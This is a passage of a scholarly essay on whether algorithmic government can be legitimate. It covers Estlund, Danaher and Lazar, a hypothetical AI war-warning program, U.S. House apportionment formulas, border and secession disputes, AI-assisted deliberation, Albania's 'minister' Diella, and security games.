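Estlund argues that nobody may rule over others without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. Qualified views exclude deranged or vicious ones but include many that are mistaken. Rule by the wise fails this test because qualified people disagree about who is wise. Estlund's main example was the proposal, defended by John Stuart Mill, to give educated people extra votes. Education might improve judgement, but educated people may also share biases that outsiders have reason to suspect but cannot measure.

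When the ministry moved every aircraft to the frontier, one province lost its air cover. A citizen of that province could make the same complaint about the program. Analysts in the capital labelled its training cases, and she suspects that they took threats to the capital more seriously than threats to her town, although she cannot point to the line of code where this happened. The program has an advantage over a panel of experts, because testers can give it the same crisis with the capital and her town swapped and see whether its answer changes. But testing cannot resolve her objection to how the program weighs things on which there is no agreed right answer.

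Estlund thought the quality of decisions mattered, and he required a democracy to do better than chance. But he held that a democracy could have authority even if another arrangement would do better, so long as that arrangement was open to qualified objections. A program that made better decisions than every parliament would therefore still have to pass the test of acceptability.

Estlund's test may be too strict. Stone and Mittelstadt find a similar difficulty in Rawls's theory. Reasons that all reasonable citizens share can settle whether citizens should have equal votes, but they cannot settle detailed questions, such as how many harmless defendants a court should detain to avoid releasing one dangerous one. The threshold for a first strike is also a detailed question, and no number would satisfy everyone. A number chosen by a parliament would face the same objections, but a democracy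 can answer them by pointing to the procedure, since people who reject the number may still accept that an equal vote was a fair way to choose it. So on Estlund's test it matters a great deal who sets the program's threshold and by what procedure.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher extended Estlund's argument to algocracy, government in which algorithms make or heavily constrain public decisions. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) treats Danaher's argument as the leading example of its kind.

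Danaher's first premise is that a legitimate procedure must let the people subject to it participate in it and understand it. This follows from a test like Estlund's, because people cannot accept a rationale they cannot grasp. His second premise is that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Few citizens can follow a trained model, and when engineers call one interpretable, they often mean that other engineers can interpret it. Danaher noted that this would not be enough for politics. If both premises are true, algocracy threatens the legitimacy of even good public decisions.

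The danger of letting machines decide differs from that of rule by the wise because no group has to seize power or even want it. The president still signs the orders and her ministers still sit in cabinet, but they have less to discuss each year.

One response is resistance, or keeping algorithms out of public decisions. Danaher illustrated the drawback with taxation. Revenue agencies are short of staff, and programs can find patterns of evasion that inspectors miss, so a country that refused to use them would have less money for schools and hospitals. The drawback could be greater for a defence ministry, since a neighbouring country might still use algorithms.

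The alternative to resistance is accommodation, which means keeping the algorithms and helping people keep up with them. Danaher considered human review of automated decisions, enhancement of human intelligence, technology that lets citizens watch officials in return, and programs that work for individual citizens. He doubted that resistance or accommodation would succeed without putting at risk other things people value. Human review is the easiest of these to write into law, but a reviewer who cannot follow the program's reasoning can do little more than decide whether to trust it. Filming the war room would show who used the program but not how it arrived at 87 per cent. A citizen who used her own program to check the government's would depend on two programs she did not understand.

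Publishing the code would not satisfy the first premise either. Suppose a town must consult its residents before changing a law, and it holds the consultation somewhere only a helicopter can reach. Anyone may attend, but the town can hardly claim to have consulted the poor. Learning enough statistics to question a warning program is also expensive. A conscript from a poor family is less likely to manage it than a contractor's lawyer, though the conscript is the one who will go to the frontier. Even citizens who could learn enough have little reason to, because one informed vote so rarely changes anything.

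### Lazar's duty to explain

Danaher asks that the public understand how it is governed. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar argues more specifically that people in power must be able to explain their decisions well enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether they are using their power properly and have a right to it.

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. Such power threatens freedom and equality even when those who hold it mean well. Citizens restore some equality by authorising certain people to hold power, setting limits on how they use it and removing them if they exceed those limits. Citizens can do none of this without knowing how power is used. A state whose citizens could never find out whether it kept to its limits would not be treating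 them as equals, even if it kept to every one.

Lazar also compares authorisation to consent, which has to be informed. In one of his examples, a town decides to appoint 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and in secret, and keeps no record. The next day strangers tell people to pick up rubbish, and none of them can prove that he is a constable. Lazar concludes that the town has tried to give them authority and failed. The reservist with a message on his telephone is in a similar position. The message may come from the system that parliament approved, from a contractor's test or from the neighbouring country's hackers, and unless he can tell which, it is hard to see how it could bind him.

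A useful explanation covers the rules the program applied, the data it learned from, whether a small change in the inputs would have reversed its answer, and which people made the choices behind it. It should also let an auditor trace each person's authority back to the voters. Lazar illustrates what this can reveal with Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a rule that should not have been used.

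Lazar does not require officials to explain every decision as it happens, which might seem impossible in eight minutes. They can explain the system as a whole beforehand. He thinks an army should explain its use of AI to the civilian population's representatives in a secure setting, not to its enemies, because it acts in the population's name and with its money. These limits make the duty practicable, but most citizens would have to trust a committee that met behind closed doors. The families being bombed would receive no explanation from anyone, since Lazar's duty is owed mainly to the community that authorises the power.

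Lazar rejects the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation when lives are at stake. The objection draws on medicine, where a patient would rather take a drug that works for unknown reasons than a well-understood drug that works less well. He argues that the same reasoning would justify a wise dictator, whom people have good reason to overthrow simply because he is a dictator. He adds that medicine has safeguards that power often lacks. Doctors can measure in trials whether a drug works, patients have grounds to trust them, and both want the patient to recover. The president's program has not been tested against real surprise attacks, and her aim of winning an election may conflict with the public's interests.

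### Replies from the defenders

Human officials are opaque too. One critic of Danaher's argument imagines a queen who tries criminal cases. She is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost, and she likes to please the nobles. She appoints a sage who looks at the evidence and announces a verdict without ever giving reasons. Trustworthy auditors find that the queen judges more accurately with the sage's advice, and more accurately still when she always defers to it. The critic argues that if we would welcome the sage, we should be willing to welcome an equally accurate opaque program.

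Research on real judges supports part of this. In studies of bail hearings, judges claimed to weigh a complex set of factors, including a defendant's ties to the community, but their decisions mostly followed the prosecutor's recommendation, so their stated reasons were a poor guide to how they decided. Lazar replies that institutions can explain a decision without knowing what the officials were thinking, by showing which procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who had the power to decide. This works well for a court that keeps a transcript, but less well for a president who decides alone and gives the order by telephone.

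A larger gap in the story is that it assumes the queen is entitled to judge. It can show that someone who already has authority may sometimes do well to defer to an opaque adviser, but the sage would have no right to try cases in a country the queen never ruled. The story also relies on auditors who have many past trials to check, and an auditor of first strikes would have almost no past cases.

Volkov criticises Danaher for a different reason. He accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because secretive rule can violate the public's rights and the government's obligations to them. A minister who conceals her reasons, for example, evades her duty to answer to parliament. Volkov argues that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant way, so the standards used to condemn opaque human rulers apply to them with less force. He concludes that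 anyone who thinks algocracy is illegitimate needs new grounds.

Volkov's point is a good objection to the claim that opacity is wrong in itself. It helps an actual government less, because the people who install the program still have their obligations afterwards. If the minister can no longer answer parliament's questions because she doesn't understand how the program works, she has put herself in that position. The objection is strongest for a system with no minister responsible for it, but no state has such a system.

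Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, go further and argue that automation can make people freer. They start from the republican theory of freedom associated with Philip Pettit, which holds that a person is unfree when someone else has uncontrolled power to interfere in her life, even if the other person never uses it. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree. The rule of law reduces such domination, but officials must interpret the law, and a citizen whom a policeman may search on "reasonable suspicion" still depends to some extent on the policeman's will. An automated system has no will to impose and no moods, and it cannot be swayed by flattery.

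If the system merely carries out the wishes of whoever built it, people are still dominated, now by its builder. Sparks and Jayaram respond that general rules fixed in advance are better than case-by-case discretion. They add that the people's representatives, or those they delegate to, should put the system in place, that citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and that it should count only factors everyone can accept. They admit some discomfort with this result, and suggest that freedom and equality may depend partly on having valuable relationships with the people in power, as well as on avoiding bad ones.

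Their argument suits an exemption board for conscripts well. The law lists the grounds for exemption, a colonel's nephew gets no special treatment, and an applicant can appeal. The argument suits the decision to strike first much less well, because there is no settled rule and the program has to make one as well as apply it. A trained classifier also lacks much of the predictability that makes rules liberating, since nobody can read its weights the way a reservist can read a statute and plan his year around it.

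### Voting to install the system

Several of these arguments suggest holding a vote. Lazar (2024) does not want governments to give up algorithmic power altogether, and argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that they can use it properly if its aims, its procedures and the authority behind it are all justified. Suppose the country holds a referendum, and 60 per cent vote to let the warning program order mobilisation and, in an extreme case, a strike.

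The vote would give the program a better claim to authority than any accuracy score could. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that democratic authorisation need not involve voters in technical matters. Legislators authorise insurance companies, for example, by setting rules on capital and discrimination, and leave the companies to calculate premiums. Parliament could similarly decide which harms the warning program must count and leave the modelling to engineers. But they argue that elections must be free, candidates must campaign on clear policies, voters must have the information to judge them, and people must be able to contest decisions afterwards. Where influence is unequal, the authorisation confers only a degree of legitimacy.

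The analogy with insurance is weakest on the last condition. A driver can dispute her premium, and the company can refund it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), which is concerned with whether the public recognises power as rightful, likewise calls for an impartial second look and a remedy for anyone affected by an automated decision. After a strike has destroyed an airfield, there can be an inquiry and perhaps compensation, but a second look comes too late to prevent the damage. The division of labour is also less clear than in insurance, because engineers who label doubtful border incidents are making value judgements that parliament believed it had kept for itself.

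A vote also authorises the system only for as long as voters can withdraw their authorisation. Lazar includes this condition in the comparison with consent. A patient can change her mind on the way to the operating theatre, and a public has to know whether its authorisation is still current so that it can reverse the decision. The law may allow withdrawal even when circumstances prevent it. After fifteen years with the program, the ministry has retired its analysts and no serving officer has ever run a mobilisation by hand. Switching the program off might tempt the neighbour to attack. Parliament could not assemble to vote in the eight minutes when withdrawal would matter most.

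Regular renewal would help, but members of parliament would have almost no evidence about what they most wanted to know, which is how the program performs in a real attack. Suppose the authorisation expires every two years unless parliament extends it and, as assumed earlier, the program gives a false alarm in 2 per cent of quiet weeks and an attack occurs in one week out of a thousand. In 104 weeks, parliament would see about two false alarms and have about a one in ten chance of seeing a real attack. Members could at least judge whether officials had respected the limits, whether the ministry could still manage without the program, and whether engineers had changed it since the last vote.

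A country might want to give up the power to withdraw a machine's military command, since a threat that no successor can cancel may deter an enemy. Democracies already limit their own power through independent central banks and rights that a simple majority cannot repeal. But governments appoint new central bankers, legislatures can rewrite the bank's statute, and entrenched rights mostly protect people's ability to take part in later decisions. An irrevocable grant of military command takes that ability away. Mill held that nobody can validly sell himself into slavery, because the sale abandons the freedom that gave others a reason to respect his choices. The same objection applies to a people that hands over command permanently, and such a people also gives up the freedom of its children, who had no vote.

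Even a perfect referendum on giving a machine authority over war would exclude the neighbouring country's citizens. The same problem arises with a human president, since those citizens did not elect the president either. Under just war theory, the decision to go to war must come from a competent authority, but that authority does not need the enemy's agreement.

### The president as the alternative

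So far the program has mostly been compared with parliaments that deliberate and voters who understand the issues. At three in the morning, the real alternative is one frightened leader. She consults nobody in those eight minutes, and she cannot explain her instinct any more than the officer can explain the score. Giving one leader sole command satisfies few of the conditions that philosophers have set for the machine.

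The program's decisions might even be easier to explain than the president's. It can keep a complete log, and investigators can run it again with one input altered to see what made the difference, which they cannot do with a president. The program might also do better on domination, since neighbouring countries and the president's own soldiers depend on her state of mind. The president's advantage is that the voters chose her, can remove her and can put her on trial. Removing her will not bring back the dead, but the prospect of it may make her more careful, whereas a program has no career or liberty to lose.

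If the leader is a dictator who took power by force, that advantage disappears. He has no authority for the program to displace, and if it were less likely than he is to start a needless war, people on both sides of the border would be safer with it. But he would choose the program, set its threshold and decide when to ignore it. None of the conditions in Sparks and Jayaram would hold, and the program would have no more standing than he does. Using it for a narrow purpose might still be permissible. Lazar allows that a sufficiently urgent moral need can override the lack of authority, and shooting down missiles already headed for a city is a plausible case.

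Parliament could require the president and the program to agree before any first strike. Suppose each would strike in 10 of 100 false alarms and 80 of 100 real attacks. If their errors are independent, requiring agreement reduces needless strikes from 10 to 1 and justified ones from 80 to 64. If the president simply goes along with the program, as people often do with automated advice, the errors are not independent and the protection largely disappears.

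Under this rule the program could never start a war by itself, and voters could remove the person who did. But its veto would still give it power over people's lives. In 16 of every 100 real attacks, the program would stop the president when she was ready to strike, and parliament would have to decide in advance which minister would answer for the losses.

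## Borders, seats and constitutions

A parliament can require a program's agreement before a first strike only if enough members vote for that rule, and someone has already decided how many members each region has. In the United States, a formula has divided the seats of the House of Representatives among the states after every census since 1930, and no legislator has to vote on the result.

### The formula for the House of Representatives

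The U.S. Constitution requires House seats to be divided among the states by population. Congress used to pass a new apportionment law after each ten-year census, but it failed to agree on one after the 1920 census. The U.S. Census Bureau blames rural politicians who stood to lose power as the cities grew. *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment* (Napolio and Jenkins, 2023) likewise found that party and self-interest shaped members' votes throughout the decade. The compromise of 1929 let Congress keep choosing a method after each census. If Congress did nothing, seats would be reassigned automatically using the new population figures and the previous method, according to Campaigns & Elections' *Reapportionment Then and Now*.

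A 1941 law then fixed a single method, called equal proportions. Under the statute, whose text is on FindLaw, the president sends Congress a statement of each state's population and the number of seats the method gives it. The states are entitled to those seats unless Congress passes another law.

A method is necessary because regional populations rarely divide into whole numbers of seats. Suppose the country with the warning program has a ten-seat parliament and three regions: the capital with 5,300 people, the coast with 3,100 and the frontier with 1,600. At one seat per 1,000 people, their exact shares are 5.3, 3.1 and 1.6 seats.

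Alexander Hamilton's method first gives each region the whole number of seats in its share, which fills nine seats (5, 3 and 1). The last seat goes to the frontier, which has the largest fraction left over, so the result is 5, 3 and 2.

Thomas Jefferson's method drops the fractions and lowers the number of people per seat until the whole numbers add up to ten. At 850 people per seat, the shares are 6.2, 3.6 and 1.9, so the seats are split 6, 3 and 1.

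Equal proportions, which mathematicians call the Huntington–Hill method, first gives every region one seat. It then awards the others one at a time to the region with the highest priority number, P / √(n(n − 1)), where P is the region's population and n is the number of the seat it would receive next. After nine seats the regions again have 5, 3 and 1, and their priority numbers for the tenth are

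capital: 5,300 / √(6 × 5) ≈ 968

coast: 3,100 / √(4 × 3) ≈ 895

frontier: 1,600 / √(2 × 1) ≈ 1,131

The frontier gets the last seat, and the result is 5, 3, 2, as under Hamilton's method.

With six seats out of ten, the capital can pass any law, including one that removes the frontier's air cover. With five, it needs at least one vote from another region. The capital can argue that 53 per cent of the people should have a parliamentary majority. The frontier can answer that under Jefferson's method its one member would represent 1,600 people, while each of the capital's members would represent about 883. Both calculations are correct, so whoever chooses the method decides whether the capital can govern alone.

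American politicians understood this from the start. George Washington vetoed a bill based on Hamilton's method for apportioning House seats, partly on Jefferson's advice. Congress then adopted Jefferson's method, which tends to favour large states such as his own Virginia, then the largest. Congress later returned to Hamilton's method and found that it could produce absurd results. After the 1880 census, Alabama would have received eight seats in a House of 299 members but only seven in a House of 300.

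In the 1920s Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences for help with apportioning House seats. The Academy's committee of mathematicians found five workable methods, each the fairest by some measure of inequality. It recommended equal proportions because that method minimises relative differences between states and ranks in the middle of the five in how much it favours small states. Party advantage also seems to have influenced the 1941 law that adopted the method. The Supreme Court later noted that the method gave a seat to Democratic Arkansas instead of Republican-leaning Michigan, and that members voted along party lines except for Michigan's Democrats, who opposed the bill.

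### Montana's lost seat

The Court made that observation in 1992 in *Department of Commerce v. Montana*. Montana had lost one of its two seats after the 1990 census, which left 803,655 people in a single district when the national average was 572,466. That district was 231,189 people above the average, while two districts would each have been 170,638 below it. Montana proposed another of the five methods, Dean's, which would have moved a seat from Washington State to Montana and left the other 48 states unchanged.

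Dean's method did better on absolute differences. It would have left the average district sizes in Montana and Washington a total of 209,165 people from the ideal, against 260,550 under equal proportions. But equal proportions did better on relative differences, with Montana 40.4 per cent from the ideal and Washington 5.4 per cent, against 42.5 and 6.7 per cent under Dean's method. The justices held unanimously that neither mathematics nor the Constitution settled which measure was better, so the choice belonged to Congress.

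The lower court had also suggested that Congress should decide afresh after every census. The justices disagreed. They thought a fixed procedure that avoided partisan controversy "supports the legitimacy of congressional action", as long as the rule could still be challenged or changed.

Several features make this automation easier to accept than the warning program. Congress adopted the rule in advance. Members knew in 1941 how it would treat Arkansas, but could not have known that it would hurt Montana fifty years later. The formula and the census totals are public, and anyone who knows school arithmetic could check all 435 seats by hand. Congress can also repeal the formula by ordinary law. Arthur Vandenberg, a senator from Michigan, insisted in 1929 that a permanent act should adapt to the "progressive state of knowledge" (quoted in Kromkowski and Kromkowski, 1991). Repeal is still harder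 than it sounds, because the states that gain seats from a formula have those extra votes when the House decides whether to change it.

A machine-learning program might allocate seats more fairly by also considering how isolated a region is or how badly earlier parliaments neglected it. But residents of a frontier region could no longer check why it had lost a seat.

The formula also leaves important decisions to people. Congress set the number of seats at 435. The statute still excludes "Indians not taxed" from the count, a phrase from a time when the government treated many Native Americans as outside the political community. State legislatures draw the districts, and the 1929 law put few federal limits on them. Computers have been more useful there as a source of evidence. When Pennsylvania's highest court struck down the state's congressional map in 2018, it relied partly on evidence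 from the political scientist Jowei Chen, who had programmed a computer to draw two sets of 500 maps. The legislature's map was more favourable to Republicans than any of them, but the judges still had to decide whether that made it unlawful.

### Dividing a dispute by points

Seats are interchangeable, but states in a border dispute often value the same things differently, and this can leave room for a bargain. In the 1990s the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor devised a procedure called Adjusted Winner to find it. Each side distributes 100 points among the things in dispute. Suppose two states bid as follows:

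| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 50 | 40 |
| Security zone | 30 | 20 |
| Water | 20 | 40 |

Each item goes at first to the state that bid more for it. The first state therefore has the territory and the security zone, worth 80 points to it, and the second has the water, worth 40. The first state must now give something back until the totals are equal, starting with the item on which the two bids are closest in proportion. The ratio is 50/40, or 1.25, for the territory and 30/20, or 1.5, for the zone, so the territory moves first. If the first state keeps a fraction x of it, the totals are equal when

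30 + 50x = 40 + 40(1 − x),

so x is 5/9. The first state keeps the zone and about 56 per cent of the territory. The second gets the water and the remaining 44 per cent. Each has 57.8 points by its own valuation.

Brams and Taylor proved that the result is always equal in this sense, that neither side would prefer the other's share, and that no other division would give one side more without giving the other less. At most one item has to be split. These properties hold for any honest bids, as long as the value of several items together equals the sum of their separate values. In a real border dispute, the values may not add up this way. A security zone might be worth much less to a state that has lost the hills behind it, and half a territory is worth less than half the points if that half contains no port.

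A state can also gain from this procedure by spying. If the first state learned the other's bids in advance, it could announce 41, 21 and 38. It would still win the territory and the zone at first, but it would appear to have gained less from them and so would have less to give back. It would keep about 73 per cent of the territory and receive 66.4 points by its true values, while the second state would receive 50.9. AI could make this worse, because a government that could forecast its rival's priorities well could do the same without spying.

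So far scholars have tested the procedure on real disputes only by supplying the governments' bids themselves. Brams and Jeffrey Togman applied it to the 1978 Camp David talks, assigning Egypt and Israel points on six issues, including Sinai, Jerusalem and diplomatic recognition. Each side got about 66 points. The procedure gave Egypt Palestinian rights and five-sixths of Sinai, and Brams and Togman compared Israel's remaining sixth to the actual treaty's limits on Egyptian forces in Sinai. The match is encouraging, but they chose the points knowing how the talks had ended. David Denoon and Brams hypothetically divided the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea between China and its South-East Asian rivals, treated as one side.

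The people who live in the disputed places do not submit bids either. In the example, 44 per cent of a territory changes hands because two governments are satisfied with their totals, which would be the same even if every inhabitant objected. A government could include its citizens' wishes in its bid, but it would still decide how many points those wishes were worth. The procedure assumes that the two governments are entitled to divide the territory.

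### Who may vote on the border

The obvious way to settle a border dispute is to let the inhabitants vote, but this raises what philosophers call the boundary problem, because somebody must first decide who may vote. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people". A preliminary vote on who is eligible would not solve the problem, because it would need its own list of voters.

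The result of a vote on independence can depend on who is allowed to vote. Suppose the frontier province of a larger country has a million voters, and 60 per cent of them want independence. The rest of the country has four million voters, and 90 per cent of them want the province to stay. Inside the province is a mining district with 200,000 voters, three-quarters of whom want to stay. Independence wins by three to two in the province, but loses by four to one in the country as a whole and by three to one in the district.

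Ireland presented the same difficulty. In the 1918 general election, a party seeking independence won 73 of the island's 105 seats, but unionists had a majority in the north-east. When Britain partitioned the island, it put six counties in Northern Ireland, and two of them, Fermanagh and Tyrone, had nationalist majorities.

Some philosophers would give a vote to everyone a decision affects. Robert Goodin, who has defended this principle, showed that the electorate would, to be safe, have to include almost everyone on earth, because nobody can tell who will be affected until it is clear what the voters will decide. Others would give a vote to everyone subject to the state's laws. This produces a manageable list of voters, but it relies on borders that may themselves be in dispute. Arash Abizadeh argued, more radically, that because a border also coerces the people it keeps out, a state owes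 them a say in how it controls the border.

An AI could estimate how an independent province would affect wages, water and army bases on both sides of the new border. But it could not determine how large an effect should entitle a person to a vote, because that is a value judgement. The Northern Irish settlement of 1998 suggests how people get around the problem that a vote cannot decide who may take part in it. The governments and most of the parties negotiated an agreement, voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic approved it in separate referendums, and a united Ireland now requires consent in both places. The partition border still defined the two electorates, but most nationalists had accepted that for this purpose.

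### When a province may leave

Theories of secession concern which groups are entitled to a state of their own. Under Allen Buchanan's remedial theory, a group may secede without its government's agreement only as a remedy for serious injustice, such as massacre, an earlier conquest or repeated breaches of an agreement on self-government. The theory protects peaceful states from break-up, but it gives no such right to people who are treated decently and simply want to govern themselves.

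National theories assign the right of self-government to groups. Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz argued in 1990 that people's well-being depends partly on the standing of the cultures that shape their lives, so such groups have a qualified right to decide whether to govern themselves. This right is hard to apply because nations live among one another, and two of them may claim the same valley.

Choice theories, which Christopher Wellman has defended, allow a group to secede if most people in its territory want to, as long as both the new state and the old one could keep order and protect rights. The group needs neither a grievance nor a shared culture. These theories give the most weight to self-government, but Buchanan objects that regional leaders could use the threat of secession to extract favours, and that governments would become reluctant to give regions any autonomy that might help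 them leave. The theories also face the boundary problem, because they need a territory in which to count the majority.

Courts have left much about secession undecided. Canada's Supreme Court held in 1998 that Quebec had no right to secede unilaterally, but that a clear majority for secession on a clear question would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate. It left politicians to decide what percentage would count as a clear majority. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had not broken international law, without deciding whether Kosovo had a right to secede.

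How a machine could help depends on which theory is right. If the remedial theory is right, programs that compare satellite pictures could help establish whether soldiers had burned villages. If Wellman's theory is right, economic models could test whether both states would survive. A program is much less help with a national theory. It can map languages, religions and family ties, but the maps may show different borders, and people can belong to a nation for reasons that none of the maps show.

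### Independence, autonomy or union

Suppose everyone accepts that the province's voters should choose among independence, autonomy and union. Forty per cent prefer independence, then autonomy, then union. Thirty-five per cent prefer autonomy, then union, then independence. The remaining 25 per cent prefer union, then independence. They rank autonomy last because they expect it to bring two sets of taxes and endless quarrels.

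When voters compare the options two at a time, independence beats autonomy by 65 to 35, autonomy beats union by 75 to 25, and union beats independence by 60 to 40. Whatever the province chooses, a majority would prefer one of the other two. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

The order of votes can then decide the outcome. If the province first votes between autonomy and union, then puts the winner against independence, it becomes independent. Starting with independence against autonomy leads to union, and starting with union against independence leads to autonomy. An official or program that sets the order can therefore choose the result without changing anyone's vote.

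Ranking all three at once doesn't remove the problem. The Borda count gives two points for each first choice and one for each second. Autonomy wins with 110 points per 100 voters, against 105 for independence and 85 for union. The Schulze method, which compares chains of pairwise victories by their weakest link, picks independence, although 60 per cent of the voters prefer union to it. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options, however much computing power it uses, can meet a short list of conditions that most people would want a vote to satisfy.

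### Machines that look for common ground

Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed set of options, but negotiators can write new ones. The unionists in the province might drop their objection to autonomy if it came with a single tax office and another vote in fifteen years. Language models may be able to help, since they can read thousands of opinions and draft compromises quickly.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the best-known experiment. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who linked legitimacy to free discussion among equals. More than 5,700 people in Britain, in small groups, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 or privatise the health service. Each person first wrote an opinion privately. A language model drafted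 several statements meant to express the group's view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked these and criticised the winner, which the language model then revised.

Participants preferred the machine's statements to those written by a member of the public acting as mediator 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points, and the revised statements reflected the minority's criticisms. The researchers got similar results in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

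These effects are useful but modest. The human mediators were not professionals, so 56 per cent is a narrow win over amateurs. Participants never talked to one another, although discussion among citizens was what mattered to Habermas. The system did not check facts, and no participant's country was at stake. A group divided over independence might unanimously approve a statement that the province's future should respect all its people, and still disagree about whose police should patrol the province.

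A larger trial took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents proposed ideas for the county's next 25 years and voted on one another's, and AI tools from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, sorted and summarised the results. Jigsaw reported that more than half of roughly 4,000 ideas won at least 80 per cent agreement, including one to attract more medical specialists. The participants volunteered, so they may not have been typical, and it is easier to agree on wanting more doctors than on a border. The trial does show that AI can help a town learn what its residents think before officials draft anything.

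The people would still have to adopt a constitution drafted this way. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that a public authorises AI-made policies only if it regularly has a say in them and can learn the reasons for them, which fits the requirement that it be able to withdraw its authorisation. Training a model to find the statement most people will accept also does not ensure that the statement protects those who reject it. In the case of a constitution, they may be a small people on the frontier who need a veto because they can never win a vote.

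### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania went further, at least in name. The prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister of state for artificial intelligence to Diella, a chatbot that had been helping citizens use a government website. Its task would be to award government contracts, an area where corruption is a persistent problem. According to an EFE report in ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), Diella's avatar promised parliament decisions free of favouritism and nepotism, but the government named no individual as legally responsible for them.

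Diella had an official title, but reporters could not find that it had decided anything, whereas the House formula, which has no title, moves seats between states every ten years. A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in tenders was still unclear, and the head of the procurement agency said that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Prosecutors were meanwhile investigating managers at the state agency that built and runs Diella, on suspicion of rigging tenders for a criminal group. There was no sign that anyone had used Diella for this, but a program that cannot be bribed offers little protection if the people who control it can be.

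The actor Anila Bisha sued to have Albania's virtual minister, Diella, suspended. Bisha had agreed to lend her face and voice to a website assistant, not to a member of the government, according to Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026).

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. On 8 October 2026 the Court refused by a majority, leaving the decrees in force (Albanian Daily News, *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment*, 2026). Its announcement treated the decrees as addressed to one man, not as general rules open to this kind of review (printed in full in Epoka e Re, *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella*,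 2026). The Court also held that the members had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of government. The refusal rested on these grounds and did not endorse machine ministers.

The full reasons followed on 9 November. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as a platform that officials use to process procurement data, with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. Albania therefore has no AI minister in law. The judges added that technology cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Officials who use AI to exercise such powers remain responsible for the results. They also need a clear legal basis, human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data.

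Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. According to *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), they thought the Court should have ruled on the substance, because a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and presenting a program as a minister is more than a question of image. Their objection has force even if Diella decides nothing, because a company that loses a tender needs to know whom to challenge, and that is harder to tell when the minister cannot resign or stand trial.

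Rama has also announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. In *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*, he promises that anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it by hand. This could be a safeguard for contracts, since a losing bidder can compare prices and qualifications. It would work less well if a trained model scored the bids, because the bidder could see that the winning bid looked worse but not why the model chose it.

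## Dividing troops, budgets and protection

A town that loses its patrols can rarely find out why, because police and armies hide their deployments from attackers and therefore from the public. Even so, security allocation was one of the first areas where governments used software to help make decisions. American agencies have used it to schedule patrols since 2007, partly because people are bad at making schedules unpredictable.

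### One patrol and two sites

Suppose the president's ministry has one patrol to guard a fuel depot worth 10 and a bridge worth 4. An attacker watches for weeks before he picks a target. The patrol stops any attack on the site it is guarding, and the attacker gains whatever the ministry loses. If the patrol always guards the depot, he destroys the bridge. If it alternates, he waits for a day when the depot is unguarded. The ministry does better to pick each day's site at random, with higher odds for the depot.

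Let c be the share of days the patrol spends at the depot. The attacker can work out c by watching, but he cannot know where the patrol will be tomorrow. An attack on the depot costs the ministry 10(1 − c) on average, and an attack on the bridge costs it 4c. He will choose whichever is larger, so the ministry should make them equal:

10(1 − c) = 4c, which gives c = 10/14 ≈ 0.71.

If the depot is covered 71 per cent of the time, the expected loss is about 2.9 wherever the attacker strikes. Any other schedule would let him cause a larger expected loss at one of the targets.

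Suppose an official points out that the bridge is the only road to a hospital and raises its value to 8. The same calculation gives c = 10/18, or about 56 per cent, and the patrol spends much more of its time at the bridge. The software solves both versions correctly, but it cannot discover whether the bridge is worth 4 or 8, so somebody has to decide, as with the weights on lives.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting. They call it a security game when the first side is guarding something. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) acknowledges "legitimate concerns" about whether the model suits every case. For example, an attacker who strikes on impulse has not observed the defender's strategy first.

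### ARMOR, IRIS and PROTECT

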